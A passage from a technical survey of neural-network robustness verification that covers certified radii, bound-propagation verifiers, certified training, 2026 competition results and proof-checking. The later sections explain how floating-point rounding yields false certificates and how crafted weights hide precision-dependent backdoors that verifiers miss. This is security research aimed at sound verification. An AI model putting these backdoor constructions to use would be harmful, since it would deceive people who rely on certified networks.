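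The radii for photographs are far smaller and allow only faint noise. At a radius of 2/255, a pixel value of 128 can vary between 126 and 130 in each colour channel, and at 8/255 between 120 and 136.

Some studies measure each image's radius directly in these units. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests every whole level from 0 to 10, then 12, 14 and 16, and records the largest at which the proof succeeds, so an image provably robust up to 11 levels but not 12 is recorded as 10.

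### Robustness, loose bounds and time limits

If a verifier proves robustness for only a small share of images, the network may be fragile, the verifier's bounds may be loose, or the verifier may have run out of time. Attacks help identify the first cause, because no proof of robustness exists for an image if an attack on it succeeds within the tested radius.

De Palma ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on two CNN-7 networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. On the network trained for certification, 70.7 per cent of images withstood the attacks and OVAL proved 64.4 per cent robust, leaving 6.3 per cent undecided. On the network trained only with adversarial examples, 73.3 per cent withstood the attacks but OVAL proved only 1.2 per cent robust, so the true share of robust images could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

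(The proofs cover only the first 500 test images and the attacks cover all of them, so differences of a few points mean little. On TinyImageNet, the share proved on the first 500 images was even slightly higher than the share of the whole test set that withstood the attacks.)

Loose bounds are easiest to see when two verifiers are run on the same network. For example, DeepPoly proved many more MNIST images robust than DeepZ did at the same radius. The 2026 competition allows a similar comparison for splitting, or dividing the problem into parts. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which also splits, proved 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a graphics processor and the benchmarks often leave out easy cases. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 problems,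 for example, had already removed every image that simple bounds could settle, and there SuperSimple proved none while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

Ladner and colleagues report the number of timeouts for six networks trained for certification, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Counting every timeout as a proof gives the highest certified accuracy that unlimited time could reveal, so the timeouts show how much the time limit could have lowered the result at most.

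| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
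| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, the wide network scores almost six points lower than the narrow one, but it has so many timeouts that resolving them could reverse the order. At 8/255, the time limit has little effect, and the figures are low because of the networks themselves.

Finding out more by raising the time limit takes a lot of computing time. The 2,994 timeouts in the table already used about 35 days. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and reached the same conclusions in their comparison of training methods. For networks trained by two of the methods at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours and from 1,585 to 227 hours.

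### Training for certification

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network's scores are wrong. Certified training computes this loss from a verifier's lower bound on the margin, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. The bound usually comes from interval arithmetic, the crudest method, and training with it is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Tighter relaxations generally give worse results in training. De Palma attributes this to interval bounds being relatively smooth and continuous, which makes them easier to optimise.

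Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy, so newer methods mix them with attacks. CC-IBP takes the margin m_attack that an attack reaches and the interval lower bound m_interval, and computes the loss from

(1 − w)·m_attack + w·m_interval,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. For the small network at ε = 0.4, the worst margin is 0.7 and the interval bound is −0.1, so with w = 0.5 the method trains on a margin of 0.3. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses in the same way instead of the two margins. SABR computes interval bounds over a smaller box around an adversarial example. None of these mixed losses proves anything during training, and a branch-and-bound verifier has to supply the proofs afterwards.

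De Palma's experiments show the benefit and the drawback of certified training on networks of the same design. In each pair below, the first figure is for training with adversarial examples and the second is for certified training.

| Data and ε | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% → 81.6% | 73.3% → 70.7% | 1.2% → 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% → 55.1% | 41.6% → 36.8% | 0% → 35.8% |
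| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% → 43.8% | 34.2% → 32.3% | 17.4% → 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, 1/255 | 40.3% → 28.2% | 25.3% → 17.9% | 0% → 5.6% |

At 2/255, certified training lowers accuracy by nearly seven points and lets a verifier prove most images robust. At 8/255, it lowers accuracy by 23 points. In every row, fewer images withstand the attacks after certified training than before. Certified training increases the part of the exact radii that a verifier can prove, but there is no sign here that the exact radii themselves grow.

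Results at a fixed ε don't show how much the certified radii vary between networks. On CIFAR-10, Nurlanov and colleagues certified average radii of about 3.6 grey levels for their two networks with certified training and about 0.00002 grey levels for the ordinary one. Their interval bounds exaggerate this difference.

The certified networks in De Palma's comparison are also trained to match the internal activations of the adversarially trained ones, which slightly reduces the accuracy lost to certified training. Compared with plain CC-IBP at 2/255, this raised average accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 per cent. At 8/255, accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not change significantly.

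Kaulen and colleagues question how much of the field's progress comes from new methods. They tuned four training methods equally carefully and compared the best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy that each could reach. At a radius of 8/255, all four gave broadly similar results, and plain IBP, introduced in 2018, was still among the best for users who put accuracy first. The newer methods did better at smaller radii. They also object to the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison, so many published figures are probably somewhat too high.

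### The 2026 competition

The annual competition runs all tools on machines of equal cost with the same time limits. In 2026, the regular track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum is 2,400. The table lists the top six of the 13 tools.

| Place | Tool | Method | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported |
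|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Upper and lower lines, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Affine forms, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Upper and lower lines, DPLL(T) | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | Affine forms with linear constraints | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
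| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |

Marabou did not take part, so NeuralSAT was the main SMT-based tool. A year earlier, NeuralSAT had come second, ahead of PyRAT and CORA, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Penalties partly explain its fall to fourth place. The last column counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples, and 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 cases came from one sentence-classification benchmark. If all 94 had counted as "unknown", NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

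Two developers built the entrant Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, optimised slopes, integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. It finished within three per cent of the winner's score and had no wrong answers.

α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved, and 190 of these were in five benchmarks of image classifiers:

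| Benchmark | Size of network | Problems | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 40 |
| Fully connected networks, short time limit | 7 layers of 250 neurons | 180 | 28 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 23 |
| Networks trained for certification | CNN-7 and wide CNN-7 | 60 | 22 |

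The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The choice of problems is part of the reason. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, whereas the transformer problems allow every pixel to change by one grey level. The transformer problems also exclude images that simple bounds or an attack could settle. In addition, transformers contain more complicated nonlinear operations than ReLU.

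The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This would be the best result by far, but Ladner and colleagues note that the benchmark contains almost no counterexamples and so may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

### Why bound propagation on graphics processors leads

Computing upper and lower lines for a network is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. A verifier can also batch many branches of its search and bound them all at once. A simplex solver takes many small steps, each of which depends on the last, so it is much harder to speed up in the same way. A linear program may give a tighter bound for one branch, but in the same time the graphics processor can split that branch many times.

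α,β-CROWN also recovers some of the precision that a linear program would give. Besides optimising its slopes, it builds the constraint from each split into the bounds and adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints, some of them inferred from branches it has already examined. These do a job similar to that of conflict clauses. On smaller networks, it can hand the problem to an integer-programming solver.

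Hardware is only part of the explanation. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on machines with a graphics processor, but NNV, in fifth place, used its processor only for a method with probabilistic guarantees. PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine without a graphics processor.

### The case for SMT solving

Completeness used to be the main reason to choose an SMT solver, but branch and bound is also complete for ReLU networks, and the winning tool settled 94 per cent of the regular problems.

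Clause learning still seems to help. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT, which does not learn clauses in its basic search, on the CIFAR-100 networks (104 against 88), on TinyImageNet (100 against 75) and on the networks trained for certification (16 against 6). On a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, NeuralSAT proved all 50 unsatisfiable formulas and PyRAT proved 39. The two tools also use different bounds, so the difference can't all be attributed to clause learning, and α,β-CROWN did at least as well as NeuralSAT on all four benchmarks. PyRAT did better than NeuralSAT on the vision transformers and on networks that predict quantities for computer systems.

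SMT solvers also accept a wide range of properties, but this advantage is shrinking. The competition's new file format allows nonlinear constraints and properties that compare several networks. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum 600 points in the extended track, which included such problems. NeuralSAT did not enter that track. General SMT solvers remain useful where a rule contains arbitrary logic or polynomials, as in Mosaic's use of Z3.

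The strongest remaining argument for SMT solvers is that they have long produced proofs that another program can check. Such a proof is better evidence of robustness than a verifier's answer alone. The competition gives no points for these proofs yet, though its organisers hope to require them eventually. For measuring radii on image classifiers today, fast bounds with branch and bound are the better choice. An SMT solver is worth the extra time when the property is unusual or when somebody else must be able to check the result.

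### Changing a few pixels by any amount

Some attacks change only a few pixels, but change those completely. The ℓ0 distance counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one changed. An image with 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so a verifier cannot test each set separately.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) combines linear bounds with a search over sets of pixels. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the pixels, then works out how far changing each pixel alone could lower that bound. The five largest reductions together give the worst change to five pixels, so the verifier doesn't have to list the sets. The bound is often too loose because the same linear approximation must hold for every choice of five pixels.

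If the proof fails, FocusBranch divides the problem according to where the changed pixels lie. Suppose an image has eight pixels, four may change, and changing pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 would do the most damage. In the part of the problem where at least two of the changed pixels are among 1, 3, 7 and 8, the adversary can change at most two of the most damaging pixels, so the lower bound rises. To divide a part further, the verifier either fixes the position of one more changed pixel or replaces the chosen group with smaller overlapping groups that together cover every case. It samples some subproblems in advance to estimate which plan will be fastest. Once it has fixed all the positions, it passes any unresolved case to a MILP solver.

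Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons, mostly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They excluded images with a known counterexample within the allowed number of pixels.

| Pixels changed | Images tested | Proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

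At five pixels, the best earlier verifier proved 375 of the 740. The time limit was 30 minutes per image for most networks and an hour for the largest. Deng and colleagues tested the largest network and the one CIFAR-10 network only at three pixels, because the bounds were too loose beyond that. FocusBranch proved eight of nine images on the largest network and four of five on the CIFAR-10 network.

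Training a network to resist changes to a few pixels has much the same effect as training does for L-infinity changes. Deng and colleagues retrained an MNIST network with 1,000 neurons in this way. At five pixels, the number of images without a known counterexample rose only from 68 to 70 out of 100, but the number proved robust rose from 47 to 61. At six pixels, the number proved robust rose from 13 to 29. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on these 100 images.

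### Lipschitz bounds

Another way to certify a radius is to limit how fast the scores can change. If no score changes by more than L times the change in the input, then a perturbation of size r can lower the correct score by at most L·r and raise another by at most L·r. The answer is therefore safe for every r below

margin / (2L).

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. Once it is known, certifying an image takes a single run of the network.

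For the small network, each score changes by at most twice the largest change to an input coordinate, so L = 2 and the certified radius is 1.5/4 = 0.375, the same as with interval arithmetic. Bounding the margin directly doubles this to the exact radius, 1.5/2 = 0.75, because the margin also changes by at most twice the largest input change. On larger networks, a tight constant is hard to find, and multiplying the layers' constants together usually gives a very loose one.

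Designers can avoid this by building networks from special layers that keep L at 1. These networks work best for Euclidean distance, but De Palma notes that they also beat ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. SortNet is the best of them. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at radii this large, which would explain why the training methods compared by Kaulen and colleagues have stalled there. A Lipschitz certificate is as conclusive as one from a verifier, but it requires the designer to choose the architecture in advance.

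### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, built around the original network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the probability of that answer is at least p, and p is more than one half, the majority answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The method needs no information about the network's weights, so it can be used on networks far too large for affine arithmetic or an SMT solver.

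*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses noise with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10. It picks the most common answer from 100 noisy copies and estimates that answer's probability, p, from another 10,000, allowing a 0.1 per cent chance that the estimate is too high. Certifying a radius of 0.25 requires p of at least 0.84. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.9993 and the radius about 0.80, so larger radii need more copies or more noise.

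These Euclidean radii are not comparable with the L-infinity ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a Euclidean distance of 0.25 allows one value to change by 64 grey levels, or each of them by only about 1.15. A Euclidean certificate of 0.25 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of about 1.15/255, while an L-infinity certificate of 2/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.008. The smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so a user who runs the network once on the original image gets no guarantee.

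## Does the certificate hold for the network that actually runs?

A certificate applies to a mathematical function, but the program that runs may compute something slightly different. Most verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. On ordinarily trained networks, rounding has so far broken certificates mainly where the proof barely succeeds. Someone who chooses the weights can also break certificates for ordinary images. Bugs in the verifier can make a certificate wrong too.

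### Rounding depends on the order of a sum

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, the traditional format for running networks, keeps 24. Above 16,777,216, which is 2^24, it can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The sum of three numbers can then depend on the order of the additions:

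- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1 both times, but the same thing happens there with 2^53.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and software can add them in any order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs.

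### Failures at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to turn such errors into false certificates systematically. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on integer programming, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 2/255. Their attack has three steps:

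1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove it robust. Lowering the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find a perturbed image whose margin is almost the lowest possible.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image, keeping those that lower the margin, until the running network changes its answer.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing the convolutions. Of these successes, 16 were on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because the attack places every image at the edge of a proof, these rates don't measure how often the certificate of an ordinary image fails.

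Loose bounds give some protection against false certificates. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the MNIST images. It proved 29 of the 32 originals robust but none of the darkened versions, so it issued no false certificate. They could still make it issue one by building a network in which a decisive neuron is exactly at its activation threshold.

Rounding inside the verifier can cause a similar problem by making the certified radius slightly too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* exploits this without altering the network or the original image. Its attack moves straight towards the class boundary, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values near the edge of the certified region. On an MNIST network, it succeeded up to 15 per cent of the time when ordinary floating-point code measured the Euclidean distance. It still sometimes succeeded, though less often, when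 the distance had a rigorous upper bound. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Some attacks worked even after the radius was reduced by 0.1.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that has looser bounds but computes with exact fractions, so any failure must come from rounding in the network. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L for the margin and certifies an input if the margin exceeds L·ε, where ε is a Euclidean distance.

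Murray searched near the class boundaries of three single-precision networks and stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each, with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He then attacked every certified test image at the radii that earlier work had used for these networks (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and found no false certificates. These failed attacks don't prove that none exist, but the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

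### Networks built to exploit rounding

An attacker who supplies the weights can make the rounding errors as large as he likes. In the small network, for example, he can add B = 16,777,216 to both h1 and h2 and subtract it again after the ReLUs. In real arithmetic, both neurons are then always active near (1, 0), and the margin is 1.5 + 2·x2. The exact radius is still 0.75, and affine arithmetic can now prove robustness at every ε below 0.75.

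In single precision, the input (1, −0.01) gives:

- x1 + x2 = 0.99. Adding B gives B after rounding, and subtracting B leaves 0.
- x1 − x2 = 1.01. Adding B gives B + 2 after rounding, and subtracting B leaves 2.

The scores are y1 = 1.5 and y2 = 2, so the network outputs class 2. At (1, 0) it still outputs class 1, so a change of 0.01 is enough to flip the answer, even though its certified radius is almost 0.75.

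Murray did much the same to the three image networks, adding between one and four million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certificates barely changed. The table shows how many certificates an attack then refuted.

| Network | Euclidean radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
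|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

There may be more, since the search was not exhaustive.

Szász and colleagues instead added a neuron whose weights form a sum like the one above, so its output depends on the precision or the order of the additions. They connected this neuron to a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One of their MNIST networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another had the same two accuracies on one graphics processor, depending on whether it received ten images at a time or one.

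Eight verifiers, run in ten configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images, all missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Even DeepZ and DeepPoly, which were designed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic, missed it. All eight also missed a backdoor that adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. In that order the result is 512, but if 2^53 comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The precision backdoor changed the answers of a running network. The second backdoor exposes a weakness in the verifiers, but none of the eight software and hardware set-ups tested triggered it.

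### Outward rounding

Interval arithmetic can account for rounding by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. In the first version of the three-number sum, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes [16,777,216, 16,777,218], and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves [0, 2]. This interval contains both the true sum, 1, and the network's result, 0.

It works only if the verifier adds in the same order as the network. In the other order every step is exact, so the interval is [1, 1], which doesn't contain the 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic and the zonotope method in DeepZ and RefineZono always have failures of this kind when the order can vary. If the order is fixed and known, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rule is sound. Otherwise the verifier would need to find the order that gives the lowest result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is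 NP-hard.

In an affine form, each coefficient can be a narrow interval with ends rounded outwards. The effect is easiest to see with very coarse rounding. Take the small network at ε = 0.68 and keep only two decimal places. The ReLU rule then has λ in [0.86, 0.87] and μ in [0.15, 0.16], and the difference a1 − a2 has these parts:

| Part of a1 − a2 | Exact value | With outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
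| Centre | 0 | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| Coefficient of e1 | 0 | [−0.02, 0.02] |
| Coefficient of e2 | 1.18 | [1.16, 1.20] |
| Coefficient of e3 | 0.156 | [0.15, 0.16] |
| Coefficient of e4 | −0.156 | [−0.16, −0.15] |

The lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 0.02 − 0.02 − 1.20 − 0.16 − 0.16 = −0.06, so the proof fails. With exact coefficients the bound is about 0.008 and the proof succeeds. Part of the loss comes from a small recurrence of the dependency problem, because each coefficient is now an interval and the e1 terms no longer cancel exactly. In single precision these intervals would be about a ten-millionth wide, and the loss would hardly matter in a network this small.

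Rounding the coefficients outward covers the verifier's rounding errors. To cover the network's rounding errors as well, the verifier has to widen its bounds slightly for each operation the network rounds. In large networks, these allowances compound from layer to layer and can exceed the margin.

### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray's own certifier avoids most of this build-up. A Lipschitz constant cannot absorb rounding, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He therefore keeps the constant for the real-number network and adds two allowances to the check:

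margin > L·ε + D1 + D2

D1 bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and D2 bounds it at every other input in the region. The certifier must also show that no number grows too large for the format. The allowances for rounding error shrink if the user can measure a double-precision run of the network before deployment.

The comparison is with ERAN, a toolkit that includes DeepZ and DeepPoly. Murray used GPUPoly, ERAN's version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The table gives certified accuracy on five image sets, the last two of which contain handwritten letters and digits.

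| Data | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, single precision | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

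The last column favours GPUPoly, because Murray counted only part of its rounding error. In the single-precision mode that ERAN ships, GPUPoly certified 90.5 per cent on MNIST and almost nothing on the other four. It also had the easier task of certifying an L-infinity box that fits inside Murray's Euclidean ball. But the image networks were of a kind trained for Lipschitz certification, which probably helps Murray's method. After a one-off calculation for each network, his certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

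The precision of the arithmetic matters more than the choice of certifier. Neither certifier lost any certificates to rounding in double precision, but neither could prove anything useful in half precision, which has 11 significant bits. Murray's certifier also rejected every false certificate from his earlier searches, though on the three networks with inflated biases this was because it certified nothing at the standard radii.

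His theory covers ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh, because computing those functions introduces additional rounding errors. It assumes the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic, so it does not cover hardware that fuses several operations into one or uses its own reduced-precision formats.

### Quantised networks and bit-vectors

Quantised networks avoid the ordering problem because they compute with whole numbers. Each value is a whole number times a fixed step, such as 1/16, and sums of whole numbers are exact in any order as long as they fit in the available bits. Phones and embedded devices often run quantised networks.

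Quantising a network changes the function it computes, though, so a certificate for the original may not hold for the quantised version. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, show that using more bits does not always bring the network closer to its real-number version or make it more robust. For example, 5/16 rounds up to 1/2 with one binary place, down to 1/4 with two and up to 3/8 with three. They also give a seven-neuron network that has a counterexample in a certain region when quantised to two binary places, but none there with one or three.

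The radius can also grow. If the inputs of the small network must be multiples of 1/2, the nearest counterexample to (1, 0) has x2 = −1, so the exact radius rises from 0.75 to 1.

Giacobbe and colleagues verify the quantised network directly, with an SMT solver for bit-vectors. A bit-vector is a fixed-length string of binary digits, and the solver's formula describes what the hardware does to it at each neuron:

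1. Multiply the inputs by the weights and add up the products, using enough bits to avoid overflow. With 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, 26 bits are enough.
2. Shift the total to the right to remove the extra binary places that multiplication creates, which rounds it.
3. Add the bias and clamp the result between zero and a maximum.

Adding the products in pairs, then pairs of pairs, leaves the formula's meaning unchanged but makes it far easier to solve than adding them one after another. On an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and 6 to 10 bits, the solver found every attack within 16 hours using the paired sums, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes. With one long sum, it ran out of time on every problem above 6 bits. The experiments also confirmed that Reluplex, which analyses the real-number network, can give wrong results for the quantised one, and does so more often with fewer bits.

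Jia and Rinard also recommend quantisation, because it lets the verifier and the running network do exactly the same arithmetic. But solving these bit-vector queries took hours on a network that would be very small for a bound-based verifier.

### Verifying the network's code

Another option is to translate the network into a C program and give it to a general program verifier that models floating-point operations exactly or conservatively. The proof then covers the code itself, including the order of its additions. Murray reports that program verifiers solve few of the problems in one benchmark of this kind, even though its largest networks have 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network in his own tests. FMIPVerify, which adds rounding errors to an integer program, has handled MNIST images only after they were shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

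So far, a user who needs a guarantee for the running program has to accept a small network, whole-number arithmetic or a Lipschitz certificate. All of these options also require the user to decide in advance how the network will run. Jia and Rinard suggest documenting explicitly which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to settle disagreements between verifiers. Earlier editions of the annual competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this enlarges the region and so changes the problem. For example, the small network is robust at ε = 0.74999. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit (1, −0.75005), which lies just outside the region and changes the network's answer. The competition would then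 accept both a correct proof of robustness and this false counterexample.

The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and look at the output:

- If the output meets the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
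- If the output misses them by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

The second rule protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's. Ladner and colleagues call the arrangement a compromise because the reference program also rounds. The arrangement makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on the software.

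### A proof that another program can check

No such test exists for a proof of robustness, and verifiers contain bugs as well as rounding errors. One solution is for the verifier to output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this feature to Marabou.

Their method records the same kind of weighted sum that PICID uses to trace contradictions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a sum exists whenever linear constraints have no common solution. Finding the weights, or multipliers, may take a long search, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

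The small network at ε = 0.7 needs one case split, on the second neuron. In the case where that neuron is active, these constraints describe a counterexample:

| Constraint | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| a1 − h1 ≥ 0 | A ReLU's output is never below its input | 1 |
| h2 − a2 = 0 | The second neuron is active | 1 |
| a2 − a1 − 1.5 ≥ 0 | Class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 | 1 |
| h1 − x1 − x2 = 0 | First layer | 1 |
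| x1 − x2 − h2 = 0 | First layer | 1 |
| x2 + 0.7 ≥ 0 | Input region | 2 |

Multiplying and adding the left-hand sides cancels every variable and leaves −0.1, while the right-hand sides add up to zero. Together the constraints imply −0.1 ≥ 0, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists in this case. In the other case, a2 is zero, and adding −a2 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ 0 and a2 − a1 − 1.5 ≥ 0 gives −1.5 ≥ 0, which is also impossible.

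The full proof is Marabou's tree of case splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker must confirm that each split covers both phases of a ReLU in the network, and that each list of multipliers produces a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose its splits or found the multipliers.

Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a search, and recording every step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one list of multipliers for each current bound and update it when the bound changes. Some tightening steps use a ReLU rather than a linear equation, for instance when an upper limit of 5 on a neuron's output implies the same limit on its input. The proof records these steps separately, and the checker accepts each one only if it follows one of a few agreed rules.

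Isac and colleagues tested this on 113 ACAS Xu problems that Marabou had solved by showing that no counterexample exists. Writing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average. The proofs had more than 1.46 million closed cases, and the checker rejected 77 of these, 55 in a single problem. The 77 cases were passed to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds per case that they had no solution. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although its multipliers were wrong in these cases. General solvers are far too slow to verify whole networks, but here cvc5 only had to check a few small cases.

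### Checking the checker

The first checker was itself an ordinary C++ program that used floating point. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a new one written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The new checker computes with exact numbers, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a proof tree, the verification problem has no solution. The proof uses a version of Farkas' lemma for the leaves of the tree and shows that the two sides of each split cover every case.

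The new checker accepted all the proofs in two sets of tests, 276 on a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and 180 on a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. The tests left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes. Marabou took about five and a half seconds to solve a problem. To check its proof, the C++ checker took a few hundredths of a second or less, and the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds.

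For these tests, Desmartin and colleagues switched off the tightening steps that rely on ReLUs. The Imandra program can check these steps, but the theorem does not cover them yet, and Marabou needs them for larger networks. The theorem also starts from the constraints that Marabou received, so an error in translating the network into constraints would go unnoticed.

Even a checked proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers. A perfect checker would accept a proof that the small network with the inflated values is robust at ε = 0.7, although changing the input by 0.01 flips its answer in single precision.

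### Proving the rules and the code

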